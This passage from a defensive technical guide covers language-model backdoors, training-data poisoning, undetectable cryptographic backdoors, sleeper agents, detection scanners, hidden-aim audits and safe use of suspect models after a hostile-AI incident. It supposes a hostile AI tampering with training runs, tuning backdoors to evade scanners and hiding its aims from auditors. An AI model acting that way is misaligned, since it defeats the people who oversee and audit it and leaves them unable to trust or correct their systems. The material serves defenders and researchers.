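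With one kind of trigger, the model with 4 billion weights issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the model with 600 million weights. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts, even in the larger model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command and scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. Capability tests therefore cannot show whether a model has a backdoor. The largest model still issued the command occasionally when poisoned text made up 0.0005 per cent of its training data, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

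People are unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of 260 billion tokens by reading a random sample. If the documents average 1,000 tokens each, the dataset contains 260 million of them. A sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a poisoned document, and people would have to read about 3 million for a 95 per cent chance.

An AI that controlled the training program could leave the stored data unchanged and add its own examples during the run, much as SUNSPOT swapped a source file during the build. Comparing the stored data with an archived copy would not reveal the tampering.

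The AI could also affect a new model through text it had written for other purposes. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in a small open one, but Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. The effect may therefore be narrow, but avoiding it takes little effort. Defenders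 should not train a model on text from the hostile AI or from anything that shares its base model, even if the text looks harmless.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any inspector with realistic computing power. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

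Their first construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If so, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. An inspector who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find one that the altered model treats differently. Seeing some such applications does not help the inspector make new ones.

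An inspector who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Training these models involves random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws them from a secretly skewed distribution and does everything else correctly. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, an inspector could not tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one without solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is infeasible.

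The proof assumes that those problems are hard and that the dishonest party runs the training. Its stronger form does not cover modern language models, although Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor into a language model's weights in 2024. Like Cohen's theorem on viruses, the result rules out a detector that always works, but not imperfect ones.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The argument has three steps:

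1. To install the backdoor, training has to teach the model to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones, using labelled examples of both.
2. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working detector for the trigger.
3. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model to learn, so the backdoor does not work.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The second step is the weak point for a recovery, because defenders may have no examples until the backdoor has done harm. Kaneko also assumes that the attacker influences the model only through the labels on the examples. Defenders therefore need to know whether the AI only posted documents or controlled the training servers. If it controlled the servers, inspecting the weights cannot show that the model is safe.

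Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to every input can scramble a trigger, but the user has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A few more rounds of training may not help, because an attacker can build a backdoor based on digital signatures to survive them. A customer can also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the training ran correctly, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself. A recovery team that trains its own model can get the useful part of this protection with little extra computing by seeding its random-number generator with dice rolls.

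### Searching language models for backdoors

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the triggered behaviour. Other researchers have since made progress on detecting and removing such backdoors, mostly in models they had altered themselves.

One approach is to monitor the model's internal signals while it runs. A linear probe multiplies each signal by its own weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, although the examples used to make them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a probe compared pairs of triggered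 and ordinary inputs and rated the triggered one as more suspicious in more than 99 per cent of them. A probe is useful for monitoring a model in service, but it cannot show whether the model has a trigger that has not yet appeared in its input.

A scanner can check a model for backdoors before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. According to Microsoft, the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for fragments that make the output unusually predictable or draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Triggers often work without an exact match, so part of one can be enough to reveal it. The scanner needs the model's weights, and the team tested it on models with 270 million to 14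 billion parameters.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always gave the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of containing such a backdoor, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 11 per cent. This is the best case, because the scanner did less well when the backdoor made the model write varied insecure code, and it may miss a model that an attacker has trained to ignore near-matches to the trigger. A hostile AI could also run the scanner itself and adjust its backdoor until the scanner no longer detected it.

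Finding out what a backdoor does is harder than noticing that something is wrong with a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to a sleeper agent's trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. Even when they already knew the harmful action, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct triggers only for toy backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection, found that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag is enough for a recovery team, which can discard the model without knowing its trigger.

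The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to detect backdoors. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has clean ones for comparison. Working backwards to find an input that triggers a backdoor takes more computing but did better on larger models. Both methods can raise false alarms because clean models also learn bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers can exploit those too. The programme's detectors were often tuned to one set of test models and did worse on others. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, so defenders should not rely on repairing a suspect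 model.

### Auditing models for hidden aims

A model might also have a bias that needs no special trigger, such as favouring one country in policy advice. Auditors look for such biases by questioning the model and, if allowed, by examining its weights and training data.

What auditors can find depends heavily on their access to the model. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found an aim that the organisers had trained into a model. Those three had the weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. In another exercise that year, chat access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

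In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They made 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, training each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

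With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the model's internal signals helped with some easy cases but made results slightly worse on the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate for that group across all tools was 22.2 per cent. A stronger auditor might do better, but a hostile AI might also hide its aims better than a model the researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose.

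*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested, in a smaller version with 14 billion weights. The researchers selected these from 13 models, keeping only those that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an unaltered model. The result therefore applies to strong behaviours and is little evidence that the method would uncover faint ones.

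None of these results would justify connecting a suspect model to the clean environment. An audit that finds nothing may have missed a problem, and the miss rate in the hardest AuditBench group was nearly 80 per cent.

### Old copies, retraining, small models and no model

| Option | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use a copy from before the cut-off | A few discs, if somebody stored the weights | Backdoors from people or earlier AIs; outdated knowledge |
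| Retrain from archived data | About $5,000 to $13 million in chip time, plus a trusted cluster | Poisoned documents in the archive; implants in the training machines |
| Train a small model for one job | Hours on an ordinary computer, plus staff time to check the data | False records in the data; lower accuracy |
| Do without | More staff and slower work | Human error and backlogs |

An old copy of a model is usually the best choice for general language work. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two of the optical discs in a recovery kit. The argument from dates applies, but the training data as well as the finished weights have to predate the cut-off, since 250 poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. An older model has learned from less AI-written text but is also less capable. The owner has to store the weights deliberately,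 because source code archives generally leave out files this large.

The cost of retraining depends on the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The 4-billion-weight model in Hu's experiment would need about 1,700 chip-hours, or $5,000. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 4.4 million chip-hours, or $13 million, and would take 1,000 chips six months. These figures leave out failed runs and the work of preparing data.

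Trusted chips are likely to be scarcer than money. Training chips have their own firmware and are among the most complex chips ever made, so at level 3 nobody could inspect them adequately. Compilers can be checked by running the same job on two unlike machines, but this works poorly for training. Computers round off when they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so two uncompromised machines would end up with different weights. A team can instead save the weights every hour and have a second group repeat some of those hours on identical chips with the order of addition fixed. If the run lasts 200 hours and an implant alters only one, repeating 20 hours has a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

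The archive must also hold the documents themselves, because some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls a page can change it before the team downloads it. Even a stored copy can contain text that somebody altered just before the copy was made. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Defenders should use copies with hashes recorded before the cut-off and, if the model can do its job without them, leave out sources that anyone can edit.

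Small models avoid most of these problems. An electricity operator could forecast demand from the temperature, the hour and the day of the week with about 50 weights. Its engineers could read every weight, check whether colder weather raises demand by a sensible amount, and test the forecasts against paper records from another year. Small size alone is not enough, since the stronger form of Goldwasser's proof concerns fairly simple models. But least squares, the simplest way to fit such a model, has one exact solution for well-chosen data and uses no random numbers. Two different kinds of computer will produce the same solution apart from rounding, so the team can check the training as well as the result.

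For the first weeks, most organisations should do without large models, except where people can check the answers. Doing without them will slow jobs such as the log analysis that Hugging Face's investigators gave to an AI model. Decisions that could kill someone should stay with people for longer, because an old or retrained model may still have a backdoor that nobody can find.

### Using answers that people can check

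A suspect model can still be useful if its answers can be checked without trusting it. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. Someone who wants the two prime factors of 8,633 can also take the suggestion 89 and 97 from any source and confirm it by multiplying. If a model claims that a program crashes on a certain file, staff can test the program with that file on an isolated machine.

Checking a model's answers also has to take less time than doing the work by hand. If each check takes c minutes and a fraction a of the answers are right, each usable answer takes c/a minutes of staff time on average. With five minutes per check and half the answers right, that is ten minutes, which is worthwhile for a job that takes an hour by hand but not for one that takes eight minutes.

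Many tasks have answers that staff can check only in part. A short program can confirm that a repair schedule never sends one crew to two places at once, but the model could still produce a schedule that passes this check and leaves an important substation until last. Staff should set the priorities themselves and include them in the check. When staff use a model to search logs, they can look up each suspicious entry it reports, but they cannot tell what it has left out without reading the logs themselves. They can use the reported entries as leads, but should not ​treat the model's report that a log is clean as evidence.

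A second model is a weak check on the first, even if a different company made it. Both may have been trained on the same web pages, so one set of poisoned documents could have put the same backdoor in both.

The model should run on an isolated machine, with no tools and no access to keys. The agents in Hu's experiment were dangerous because software carried out the commands they wrote. Without that software, the same model could only display them on a screen. Staff should copy out only the answer they have checked, in the simplest usable format, and keep the rest of the model's text away from other AI systems and out of future training data.
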